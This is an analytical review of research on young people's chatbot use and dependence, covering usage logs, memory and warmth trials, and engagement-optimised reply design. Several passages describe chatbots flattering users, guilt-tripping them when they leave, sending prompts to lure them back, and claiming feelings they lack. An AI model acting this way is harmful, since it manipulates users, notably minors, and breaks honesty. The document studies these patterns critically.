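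In Common Sense Media's 2026 census, by contrast, teenagers who had used AI the day before reported about an hour of use. The difference doesn't show that they overestimated, because the census figure leaves out people who hadn't used AI that day, counts time spent reading and use in browsers, and reflects another year and a half of growth. To check the teenagers' estimates, researchers would need logs and answers from the same people on the same days.

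The study's most quoted figure is that the heaviest users spent over 40 minutes a day on AI. Maheux and colleagues got this figure by adding three standard deviations to the average for weekend days, which gives about 43 minutes, not by counting users who spent that long. The same calculation for all days gives 34 minutes. Aura's press release (2026) described the heavy users as a "small subset of kids" who spend at least 30 minutes a day, but didn't say how many there were.

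The users' daily averages add up to about 4,900 minutes, so at most about 140 of the 2,072 users could have averaged 34 minutes or more. The true number must be much lower, because 140 such users would have accounted for practically all the recorded time. But the heaviest user, a child, averaged 172.5 minutes a day, which is remarkable if most of it was typing.

Night use was also uneven. Only 811 children, or 12.5% of the whole sample, ever used an AI app between 10 PM and 4 AM. Even among AI users, median use during those hours was zero, but one child averaged 84 minutes a night.

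These figures also provide little information about companion chatbots. Among the AI users, 79% used ChatGPT and only 6%, or 128 children, used Character.AI. Seven of the 17 apps with at least ten users advertised companionship, and the most popular of these was PolyBuzz, with 172 users. The study doesn't give separate times for these seven apps.

### Why an average says little about the tail

If 980 of 1,000 teenagers used a chatbot for one minute a day and the other 20 used it for 70 minutes, the mean would be 2.38 minutes, almost exactly what Aura recorded. If those 20 doubled their use, the mean would rise to only 3.78 minutes, which would still seem harmless. The median would stay at one minute however much their use grew.

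A disorder that affected 2% of users could therefore be severe and leave the average looking reassuring.

Skew can also reverse a comparison between groups. In the Aura data, median use rose with age, from 0.14 minutes a day at ages 10 to 12 to 0.28 at ages 15 to 17, while the mean fell slightly, from 2.50 to 2.33. A typical older teenager used AI more than a typical preteen, but a few very heavy users raised the preteens' mean. The choice between mean and median could therefore change which age group appears more at risk.

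Looking only at the heaviest users solves part of the problem, but a list of the 20 teenagers with the most minutes would include Carla and probably leave out Dan. The researchers could reasonably interview the teenagers on that list, as long as they also interviewed some lighter users.

### What young people type

Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026) also examined what children typed into these apps. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, they analysed keystrokes recorded between January and September 2025 from 3,363 Aura users aged 17 or under. They grouped the text into 42,355 "user-app-days", each containing everything one person typed into one AI app on one day. A language model then labelled each user-app-day with any themes it contained.

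The table gives the main results. The last column, which is not from the study, divides the number of days with a theme by the number of users who had at least one such day.

| Theme | Share of user-app-days | Share of users, ever | Days per such user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use as a tool, such as for homework or questions | 62% | 83% | 9.4 |
| Violence | 15% | 21% | 9.2 |
| Sexual role-play | 15% | 16% | 11.8 |
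| Other role-play, neither romantic nor sexual | 9% | 18% | 6.0 |
| Romantic role-play | 8% | 15% | 7.1 |
| Friend-like talk | 6% | 25% | 3.1 |
| Support with sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 3% | 12% | 3.1 |
| Practice for real social situations | 3% | 15% | 2.4 |
| Support with anger or frustration | 1% | 8% | 2.3 |

The share of kids who use AI as a tool is 83%. Aura (2026) announced this share as 62%, but that figure is the share of days.

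A quarter of the users had talked to a chatbot as they would to a friend, but they averaged only about three such days in nine months, so most can't have done it often. Fewer had tried sexual role-play, but those who had did it on almost four times as many days on average. If some kinds of chatting are more habit-forming than others, sexual role-play seems a likelier candidate than friendly conversation. But frequent use doesn't show that people were unable to stop, and a few very frequent users could account for much of the difference.

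Emotional support was rare in the logged chats, but *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* suggests that young people may deal with distress through role-play instead of asking for help. A girl whose character comforts a wounded knight may be working through her own distress, and labeling the chat as role-play wouldn't show that.

Younger children used the apps less for practical tasks. At ages 16 and 17, about 80% of days included practical tasks, 6–8% violence, and 2–8% sexual or romantic role-play. Among children under 12, around half of days included practical tasks, 15–24% violence, 11–19% sexual role-play, and 6–14% romantic role-play. These numbers are worrying if they are accurate, because such content is unsuitable for a ten-year-old.

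These figures may be imprecise. Eight users were listed as one year old, so some parents had entered the wrong birth year or shared the device. The youngest group, aged nine and under, had only 765 user-app-days, and a single child who role-played on 150 days would account for about a fifth of them. Parents of young children may also install a monitoring app for different reasons than parents of teenagers do.

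Young people mostly used ChatGPT as a tool, while companion apps such as Character.AI, PolyBuzz and CHAI had more role-play and violence. But ChatGPT has so many users that more than 450 still talked to it as a friend, over half of everyone who talked to any chatbot that way. More than 100 used it for romantic role-play.

### Do more words mean a stronger pull?

Young people sent a median of six messages per day on each app they used. The mean was 44.5 and the maximum 2,865. Days when chats included violence had the most words, followed by days with sexual role-play, romantic role-play, and emotional support. The researchers treat word count as a rough measure of engagement and suggest that these themes may hold young people's attention more.

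The method would tend to produce this result whether or not that is true. A day received a theme's label if the theme appeared even once, so someone who wrote 2,000 words had many more chances to mention a punch than someone who wrote 20. Role-play also requires at least two turns of conversation by definition, and telling a story takes more words than asking for the capital of Peru. A fairer test would group conversations by the theme of their opening messages, then compare how long they lasted.

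Aura's own figures are more dramatic. The company reports that children who get into violent storylines on companion apps type over 1,000 words a day there. Its earlier report (Aura, 2025) gave an average of 163 words per message to AI companions. The keystroke study found a median of 6.75 words per message and a maximum of 124, so Aura's average is hard to believe unless the company defined a message differently. The keystroke study's figures deserve more trust because they were peer-reviewed.

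### What Aura's records leave out

Aura's records come from families who pay for monitoring, and who may be unusual. The researchers think this makes their figures too low, because children with watchful parents probably have less freedom online. But some parents may have bought the app because their child was already in trouble online, which would make the figures too high. Monitoring itself is not rare; in *Passive Sensing of Preteens’ Smartphone Use*, a small American study, about a third of parents reported having a monitoring app on their child's phone.

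The keyboard is a more serious problem because children can switch it off whenever they like, and those with something to hide are the most likely to do so. The records also look the same whether a child doesn't chat for a day or chats on another keyboard, so they are nearly useless for finding relapses. If Dan's chats disappeared from the log for five days and then came back, he might have deleted the app and reinstalled it, switched keyboards, or moved to his laptop.

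The keystroke study recorded only the children's side of each conversation, so if a girl's messages turn romantic, we can't tell whether she or the chatbot started it. It also leaves out chatbots inside other apps, such as Snapchat's. Neither study measured distress, sleep, school results or any wish to stop, so neither can show whether the heavy users were doing badly.

Both sets of records also end before Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, and some of the role-play they describe has probably moved to other apps since then. Aura's later records could show where it went and help establish whether teenagers accepted substitutes for the characters they lost.

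Six of the keystroke study's nine authors work for Aura, which profits when parents worry. This is a reason for some caution, but the averages they published are low, so they are unlikely to have been invented to frighten parents.

### ChatGPT's heaviest voice users

The companies that run chatbots can see far more than a monitoring app can record. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, is one of the few analyses of a company's own logs. It doesn't report on teenagers separately, so it is best read as evidence about adults.

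The researchers selected users who, on at least one day in late 2024, were among the 1,000 people sending the most messages in ChatGPT's advanced voice mode. To protect privacy, no human read the conversations. A language model checked each one for signs such as seeking support, expressing affection or depending on ChatGPT emotionally. The most detailed analysis covered about 6,000 of these users, who spoke mainly English.

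Most of the very heavy ChatGPT users in the sample showed most signs of emotional reliance very rarely, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of these users, a small part of an already unusual group. For a small number, they appeared in more than half of conversations. Heavy use is different from emotional reliance, and a count of minutes would not distinguish the two.

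Phang and colleagues also followed these users over time. For most, the share of conversations with signs of emotion stayed about the same or fell, but it rose for a small group. The logs can't show why. A person whose conversations became more emotional may have grown dependent on ChatGPT or may have recently lost a parent.

### A four-week trial with adults

In an experiment by the same collaboration, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 people who completed the study had an average age of 39.9. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

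Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, ranging from about 1 to 28. Those who spent longer ended up lonelier, socialized less with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. This association doesn't prove that chatting makes people dependent, though news reports could easily present it that way.

The trial can't show that more chatting made people lonelier, because the researchers didn't assign the amount of time people spent chatting. People who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have chosen to chat more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show what would have happened to these people anyway. Where the researchers reported a simple correlation, the link was modest. Time spent chatting correlated at −0.22 with the change in socializing, which corresponds to about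 5% of the differences between people in that change.

The differences between assigned groups are better evidence of cause. People assigned the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. The chatbot's design therefore probably affected how long people used it, though part of the gap between voice and text may be because speaking takes longer than reading.

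When the researchers compared people who had spent equal time chatting, those who used either voice were less emotionally dependent than those who used text. This result is less secure than it sounds because someone who chatted for ten minutes a day was more unusual among text users than among voice users, so the people being compared were no longer similar. Voice's advantage also shrank among heavier users.

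The trial is a poor guide to compulsive use. Participants received $100 for completing a study that required daily use, so even those who wanted to stop had a reason to continue. Emotional dependence was also low after the first week, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Phang and colleagues recommend that future research concentrate on people with unusually high use, because an average may hide effects on a small group. For teenagers, that research would also need to follow ordinary use, because it would be wrong to pay them to chat every day to test whether they can stop.

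### Reading one teenager's log

Researchers can still use a detailed log to test some claims about addiction. Suppose Eli, who is sixteen, agrees to share four weeks of records from a companion app, including when each session started and ended and any changes to his phone's settings. On the first day, someone set the phone to warn him after 45 minutes in the app.

| Week | Minutes in the app | Minutes between midnight and 4 AM | Days over 45 minutes |
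|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 280 | 60 | 2 |
| 3 | 350 | 140 | 5 |
| 4 | 420 | 210 | 7 |
| Total | 1,260 | 430 | 15 |

Eli spent 430 of his 1,260 minutes in the app after midnight, or 34%. The share rose from about 10% in the first week to 50% in the fourth. This is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that the app kept him awake, because he may have been awake anyway. Night use can also have other causes, since people often feel worst at night, when nobody else is available. In *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot*, students used a support chatbot far more between 10 PM and 9 AM than during the rest of the day.

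Eli's use doubled in four weeks, rising by 70 minutes each week. This might count as tolerance on a questionnaire, but the log can't show whether the old amount has lost its effect. He may be chatting more because he found a character he likes better.

He exceeded the 45-minute limit on 15 of the 28 days, including every day of the last week. He also deleted the app on a Thursday in the third week and reinstalled it that Saturday. This looks like the strongest evidence of impaired control, and it would convince many parents.

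Two boys could have produced this same log. One set the limit himself because he was tired at school. Each night he dismisses the warning, promises himself ten more minutes and regrets it in the morning. He deleted the app to break the habit but went back to it after two days.

The other boy is writing a long fantasy story with the chatbot during the holidays and gets up at eleven. He ignores the limit his mother set. He deleted the app to make room for a game, then decided he preferred the story. He may be disobedient, but he has not failed at anything he was trying to do.

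Only the boy who wanted to stop has impaired control, and researchers would have to ask him to find that out, because more detail about his sessions would not reveal it. The app could prompt him each afternoon to enter how long he wants to chat that day. If he enters "45 minutes" on 20 days and goes over on 14 of them, he has exceeded his own limit on 70% of those days. The boy with the story might enter "until the chapter is finished" and never go past that point.

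This reintroduces self-report, but not the kind that Parry and colleagues found unreliable. The log records Eli's minutes, so he doesn't have to estimate them. He only has to say what he wants today, which he knows better than anyone else. He could still lie, especially if his parents can see what he says, so the researchers should keep his answers private.

Even frequent broken intentions wouldn't be enough for a diagnosis modelled on ICD-11's gaming disorder, which also requires the activity to take priority over other parts of life and continue despite harm. Plenty of people regularly stay up later than they meant to. Eli's school could supply his attendance and marks, and a sleep tracker could show whether he sleeps longer on nights without the app. Four weeks is also too short to show that a problem lasts. If he were still breaking his own limits after a year, and his marks and sleep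 had both declined, that would be much stronger evidence of a disorder than any total of minutes.

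## Memory and persistent characters

Eli's time in the app doubled in four weeks, and how the app works may be part of the reason. Memory is an obvious candidate, because a chatbot that asks about last week's argument seems harder to leave than one that starts over every evening. A persistent character, with the same name, manner and history each time, might have a similar effect.

### What would count as proof

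A feature drives dependence only if changing it alone changes people's later compulsive use or emotional dependence. If an app adds memory in May and its teenage users chat twice as long in July, the cause might be the school holidays or a better model released the same week as the memory feature. To rule out these explanations, the company would need to give memory to a random half of its users and compare the two halves some months later.

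A study of chatbot memory would also need to measure dependence. Researchers often measure how much people like a chatbot, how long they talk to it or how close they feel to it, but all three could rise without anyone becoming dependent. Better memory might make Carla's role-play more absorbing and her sessions longer, but she would still close the app when a friend came over. The evidence would be stronger if people with the memory feature later failed more often when they tried to cut down, or found it harder to cope without the chatbot.

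Little research meets this standard. Almost all of the studies in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* relied on surveys, and the review calls for more experiments. A survey may find that people who score high on dependence also describe their chatbots as more personal, but this could be because people who are already attached to a chatbot notice more signs that it knows them.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the 21-day comparison of a companion with word games, comes closer because it measured later use. Four weeks after the trial ended, 14 of 65 people (22%) in the chatbot group said they had kept chatting, while 40 of 65 (62%) in the word-game group said they had kept playing. Only six people were still using the chatbot. However, a chatbot differs from a word game in almost every way, so the trial can't show the effect of any one feature.

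### How a chatbot remembers an exam

A chatbot can use only what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text the model takes in at once. Besides the recent conversation and the character's description, an app can add summaries of earlier conversations and individual saved facts.

Suppose Ana tells her chatbot boyfriend on Tuesday 3 March that she is terrified of a history exam the next Monday.

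1. During that conversation, her message stays in the context window, so the replies can refer to it.
2. Afterwards, the app has a model write a short note, such as "Ana has a history exam on 9 March and is afraid of failing", and saves it with the date.
3. On Tuesday 10 March, last week's conversation has dropped out of the window. The app searches its saved notes and finds the one about the exam.
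4. The app sends the model this note, the boyfriend's description and today's date, and asks for an opening message. The model writes, "How did the history exam go? I've been thinking about you all week."

The second sentence of that message is false, because no part of the system had been thinking about her.

The search usually compares meanings instead of exact words. A program turns each note into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. It does the same with Ana's new message and computes the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

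similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. Real vectors often have more than a thousand numbers, but this example uses three for simplicity. The exam note is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), a note about her cat is (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), and her message "school was awful today" is (0.8, 0.2, 0.5). The message scores 0.98 with the exam note and 0.40 with the cat note, so the app adds the exam note to the text and leaves out the cat note.

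*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice chatbot that retrieves pieces of earlier conversations at each turn, saves a summary after every session, and prepares a personal opening line for the next one.

Any of these steps can go wrong. The note may leave out the exam, or the search may miss it. If the school cancels the exam and the app keeps the old note, the chatbot will ask about something that never happened. Even an accurate memory can come up at a bad moment. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of companions and other virtual characters. One was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had felt low two days before. In another user's role-play, a character abandoned a life-or-death fight to soothe a remembered fear of thunder.

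### How a character stays the same

The description that the app sends with every message keeps a character fairly stable, but the user's later messages can still change it because they are part of the same text. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated conversations in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They gave models written instructions to be warm or distant, then had the simulated user ask for a different manner partway through. The models' replies shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of how relationship-seeking they were.

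Much of what users recognize in a character is not in its description. In their larger study of Reddit posts, Namvarpour and colleagues quote a young user who wanted back a character's familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation. Such habits come partly from the model. When a company replaces the model, the app can send the same description and saved notes, but the new model assigns different probabilities to the next word. The old model might have opened a third of its replies with "hey, trouble", while the new one might hardly ever do so. The character keeps its name and memories, but its voice changes, and some users then grieve as if someone had died.

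Some users can partly restore a companion's old manner after an update changes it. Most of the people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used "anchor words", phrases or shared jokes that they repeated to bring the old manner back. This probably works because the phrases give the new model a pattern to continue. Others moved their companion to another company's chatbot, and one reported that the companion said the same things on Grok as it had on ChatGPT, only "maybe a little less poetic".

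### Why being remembered might lead to dependence

The simplest proposal is that people become dependent on a chatbot because it makes them feel known. A teenager who feels that nobody at home listens might keep going back to a chatbot that remembers which teacher she dislikes. But feeling known is not a direct measure of the memory feature. Sumida and colleagues had 24 students talk to the same chatbot in ten daily sessions of about five minutes. Students who enjoyed one session more than usual tended to rate the chatbot's memory higher in the next, although everyone had the same memory system. People may feel remembered partly because they already enjoy talking to the chatbot.

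Memory might also encourage self-disclosure, the sharing of private thoughts and experiences. Psychologists have long argued that friendships deepen as each person reveals more, and a chatbot that follows up on something private encourages the user to share more. Sumida and colleagues found some support for this. When a student rated the chatbot's memory one point higher on a seven-point scale, comfort with personal topics in the next session tended to be about 0.17 points higher. The difference is small, and no student used a version without memory for comparison. The memory rating also covered whether the chatbot "understands me", so it didn't measure memory alone.

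People who confide in a chatbot may come to rely on it. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), users expressed dependency after describing their problems and receiving support. But they may have confided in the chatbot because they already had nobody else. One user was sad to be venting to an AI for that reason.

A third possibility is that users stay because leaving would mean losing a shared history. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that intimate memories make it psychologically hard to switch to another product, though it doesn't test this. Some of the accounts in Namvarpour and colleagues' study fit the argument. One user kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable, and another copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters. Not wanting to lose this history could explain why someone stays with one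 app, but not why he opens it at one in the morning. Reluctance to switch isn't in itself a sign of addiction, since people also stay with a bank for years because moving is a nuisance.

Finally, users may come to see the companion as a particular partner whom no other product can replace. The companion that moved to Grok counts against this, but one poster could have recreated a character elsewhere and felt that it would not be the same one. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) suggests that some of the feeling carries over to other chatbots. People's perceptions of their own companion strongly predicted how they perceived a plain chatbot, not built for companionship, that the researchers gave them. Perhaps their experience with the first shaped how they saw the second, or some people respond warmly to any chatbot. Either would mean that the individual character matters less than its users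 believe.

### Trials that switched memory on and off

If memory produces dependence in any of these ways, people randomly assigned a chatbot with memory should become more dependent than people assigned one without it. Two large trials have tested this in adults, and memory made surprisingly little difference in either.

Researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 adults talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*). For one group, the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations. For another, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and for the third, it started fresh each day. People noticed the personalization, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot. Average closeness was practically the same with memory (4.18) as without any personalization (4.16), and it rose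 over the five days in every group.

Memory may have affected how much people revealed. The memory group didn't report more intimate conversations, but the count of personal statements in their messages rose faster over the five days. The average was 3.34, compared with 3.04 without personalization, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. If the effect is real, people may tell a chatbot with memory more than they realize, which would be a privacy concern but not dependence.

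The trial also tested for "over-reliance", a term news reports could easily misread. The test measured whether people accepted the AI's impossible suggestions for using a household object, and memory made no difference to the result. It did not measure whether they could get through an evening without the chatbot.

Before the main trial, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so they instructed it not to do so in any group. This was ethically sensible and helped separate memory from emotional intensity. But it means the trial tested memory in a restrained adviser, whereas Ana's chatbot boyfriend remembers the exam and also says he has missed her.

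In Kirk and colleagues' longer trial, about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A random half had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations. People whose chatbot had this memory rated how well it remembered them at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for those without. They also saw the chatbot as slightly more like a friend and less like a tool, by about three points out of 100. Most other effects of memory were null, including those on how engaging people found the chatbot and on their emotional and social health.

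These results are good evidence that a few weeks of using a chatbot with memory don't make most adults dependent, but weaker evidence about a history that takes a year to build. Participants chatted for at most 200 minutes in total, over twenty conversations of up to ten minutes each. That is less than Carla spends chatting in a day, so they had little shared history to lose.

### Warmth in measured doses

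Warmth had clearer effects than memory. Kirk and colleagues varied it separately in the same trial by changing the model's internal calculations. A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another such list, **v**, to push these numbers towards friendly, self-revealing replies, and added a multiple of it at one layer of the model:

new values = old values + λ**v**

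The chatbot joked, claimed experiences of its own and showed a strong interest in the relationship when λ was 1, and was formal and distant when λ was −1. Each person used it at one of five λ values, or doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), for the whole month. The table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones. The last column, which is not from the study, describes how each measure relates to dependence.

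| What people rated from 0 to 100 | Difference with warm models | What the measure most directly captures |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Liking |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 | Liking |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Usefulness |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Felt closeness |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | Self-disclosure |
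| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Attachment or possible withdrawal |
| Wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, and using its advice | +2.7 | Reliance, partly emotional |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Intention to use |

Liking, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of about 0.5, and the warmest model put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the peak.

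Duration also mattered. In the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had fallen to 4 points. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations increased, especially with the warm models. In an accompanying study of about 1,500 people who each had a single session, the model's warmth had no detectable effect on their wish for AI companionship a month later.

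Kirk and colleagues connect this to a theory of addiction in which people want something more and more while liking it less and less. Their results on this pattern are the most worrying of the trial. They classed 23% of participants as showing signs of it, and estimated that one additional person would show it for every 23 who had a warm model instead of a cold one. The estimate rose to one in 11 when they compared warm models and emotional topics with cold models and political topics.

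These findings still fall well short of showing addiction. The trial measured wanting with a single question about being sad that the conversations were over, a feeling people also have at the end of a holiday. Much of the rise came in the last week, as the study was about to end. Judging by the reported figures, roughly a fifth of those with a cold, formal chatbot also showed the pattern, which is far too many for it to indicate a disorder. Nobody in the trial tried to cut down and failed, because the researchers set the schedule and paid people to keep to it.

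At the end, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. This was a useful check on the feelings they reported, but overall, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm models than to cold ones.

The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or British politics. Emotional topics raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as the chatbot's warmth did. A teenager who takes her troubles to a fairly cold chatbot may therefore come to rely on it more than one who discusses football with a very friendly chatbot.

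It is also unclear which part of the warmth mattered. The model agreed with users much more readily at higher doses of warmth, so flattery may explain some of the effect. Users can also mistake warmth for memory. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm one rated it 13 points higher for personalization. A teenager who says her chatbot "really knows me" may therefore be describing its tone.

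### The evidence from adolescents

Every result from these trials comes from adults. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, studied 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. They read two short transcripts rather than talking to a chatbot themselves. In both, a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas turned to an AI. In the "relational" version, the AI said that it cared and would always be there. In the "transparent" version, it gave similar advice in a neutral tone and pointed out that AI doesn't experience feelings.

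Of the 253 adolescents who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the relational chatbot and 14% the transparent one. They also rated the relational one more likeable, trustworthy and human. The largest difference was in emotional closeness, which averaged 3.6 out of 5 for the relational chatbot and 2.8 for the transparent one.

The paper's description of the two chatbots as similarly helpful is doubtful. The relational chatbot scored 0.41 points higher for helpfulness, a wider gap than the 0.31 for trust, which the paper treats as a real difference. In a sample this large, the helpfulness gap would also be significant in a simple comparison of averages, so the adjustment for background factors may have hidden it. The adolescents may have thought kindness was part of being helpful.

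Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. Kim and colleagues conclude that the relational style may appeal especially to vulnerable adolescents. That may be true, but the adolescents who preferred it had an average anxiety score of 51, close to the norm of 50 for their age. The roughly 35 who preferred the transparent chatbot were less anxious than is typical for their age, with an average of 45.

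The study shows that young adolescents like a warm manner on first reading. It didn't measure dependence, and neither transcript included any memory of an earlier conversation. The student's lines also differed between the versions, so the study doesn't fully isolate even the effect of the AI's manner. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the individual cues, and suggest that future studies vary memory and phrases of commitment one at a time. So the claim that memory or a warm persona drives compulsive use is still untested in teenagers.

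### What memory does for users

The closest evidence on memory and children comes from studies of robots, and it is mostly encouraging. Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks had 46 children aged 8 to 10 meet a robot five times over two months. According to *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship* (2022), children stayed interested longer and grew closer to the robot when it used what it had stored about them. The robot also adapted the sessions to each child's interests, so memory alone may not explain the result.

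A later study, *Back to School*, used a robot that helped 113 children practise maths. After a nine-month break, the robot began by summarizing a few things it had stored about each child, and the feeling of being remembered helped sustain the relationship. These results suggest that children may respond more strongly to memory than the adults in the chatbot trials did, though a robot in a classroom is very different from an app in a bedroom. The sustained interest that is welcome when a child uses a maths tutor could be a problem with a companion.

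Forgetting causes problems too. A teenager who has explained her panic attacks once may not want to explain them again every night, and some young users in Namvarpour and colleagues' study spent a lot of effort reminding characters of things they had already said. Memory could also improve the support a chatbot gives, for example if it detected that a girl had mentioned skipping meals three times in a week and suggested that she talk to her doctor.

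Users interviewed by Guo and colleagues valued being remembered, but wanted to be able to inspect, correct and delete what a companion had stored. One wanted the companion to ask before using a memory. The researchers wrote instructions for a model to check whether a memory is still true, allowed and useful before mentioning it. Two AI judges preferred the resulting replies overall, but no users have rated them yet.

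Memory could also help someone chat less. If a user told the chatbot that he wanted to be asleep by midnight, it could remind him at five to twelve and end the conversation. Researchers could test this by recruiting people who want to chat less, giving a random half of them the reminder, and counting how many nights people in each half keep to their own limits.

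## Reply design, prompts to return and obstacles to leaving

A chatbot that ended the conversation at midnight would help some users, but it could cost the company money. Companion apps mostly earn from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so their makers have a reason to build an engagement loop, a cycle of prompt, use and reward that makes the next session more likely. Beth, who keeps deleting and reinstalling her app, might go round the loop like this on a school night:

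1. *A prompt.* At 11:40 her phone shows a message with her chatbot boyfriend's name and picture: "Still awake?" The app sent it because she hadn't opened it all day.
2. *An instant reply.* She answers, and within a second or two his reply starts to appear word by word.
3. *A reward.* He is funny, or tender, or takes her side in a quarrel.
4. *A reason to continue.* His reply ends with a question, or a hint of something he hasn't told her yet.
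5. *Resistance at exit.* When she says she has to sleep, he answers that she is leaving too soon.

If she enjoyed the evening, she is more likely to answer the next message.

General assistants have some of these stages too. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues) draws partly on the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults. It describes a common pattern in which the chatbot praises a request, answers it and then offers something more, such as other ways to cook potatoes. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, shows ChatGPT ending a reply with a teaser, "If you want, I'll tell you what it is".

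Finding these stages in an app doesn't show that they make anyone dependent. A good friend also texts first, answers quickly, asks questions and shows disappointment when you leave. To learn how a stage affects users, researchers have to change it and measure the result.

### Training a chatbot to keep people talking

The company behind CHAI, the app with many user-made characters, ran such a test on its own users. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe the method:

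1. They collected 50 million excerpts from users' chats, each ending with a reply from the chatbot.
2. They labelled a reply as engaging if, for example, the user went on chatting and didn't press the button that asks for a different reply.
3. They trained a small second model to predict this label. For any reply *r*, it gives a score *R*(*r*), the estimated probability that the reply is engaging.
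4. Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the app showed only the one with the highest *R*(*r*).

If flattery or wit kept users typing, flattering or witty replies would score higher, so nobody had to decide that the characters should flatter people or end on a cliffhanger.

The researchers then assigned new users to the plain chatbot or to one of three scoring models and followed them for 30 days. Their retention tests used groups of at least 10,000 users. The table gives the changes relative to the plain chatbot.

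| What the scoring model predicted | Length of conversations | Requests for a different reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

This is strong evidence that choosing replies for engagement brings more people back. But the percentages are relative, so if 10 of every 100 new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, a 30% gain raises that to 13. The paper's summary also reports conversations up to 70% longer, but they were only 17% longer in the group with the 30% gain in retention.

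Reply speed had a smaller effect. Delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3%, and delaying them by two seconds shortened conversations by 6%.

Irvine and colleagues didn't measure dependence in their experiment or ask whether the people who came back wanted to use the app less. The chatbot was a fairly small model by today's standards, and hiding its worst replies would have pleased almost everyone, so people may have come back because the replies were better.

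They also planned to retrain both models repeatedly on the newest conversations. Other companies have trained on users' reactions too. After withdrawing its over-flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

### Is a companion chatbot like a slot machine?

Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon published an analysis of chatbot interfaces in 2025, a year before their study of Reddit posts. As Shen and colleagues summarise it, the analysis identified four features that might encourage addictive use: replies that vary unpredictably, replies that are empathetic and agreeable, notifications, and the immediate, visual display of each reply. The unpredictable replies are the basis for comparing chatbots to slot machines. Joshi and colleagues cite the analysis for the idea that such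 replies increase the brain's dopamine response and so keep people using the product.

The comparison relies on variable-ratio reinforcement, in which a reward follows an unpredictable number of actions. In the simplest version, every action has the same probability *p* of a reward, so the first reward comes on try *k* with probability

(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1) × *p*

and takes 1/*p* tries on average. The psychologist B. F. Skinner and his colleagues found that animals on such schedules respond fast and steadily, and continue for a long time after the rewards stop. A pigeon that has received food for every peck soon has evidence that something has changed. One that is used to long gaps doesn't.

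If one reply in five delights Beth, the chance that none of ten replies in a row does is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so she can learn little from one dull evening about whether the app is still worth opening. She can also press "regenerate" for a different reply, much as a gambler pulls a slot machine's lever again.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Beth has no losses to chase, because another reply is usually free and takes only a few seconds. Some apps limit free messages, and a user told Hiniker and colleagues that arguments with a companion quickly used up the limit, after which she had to pay. But she couldn't win the money back by chatting more.

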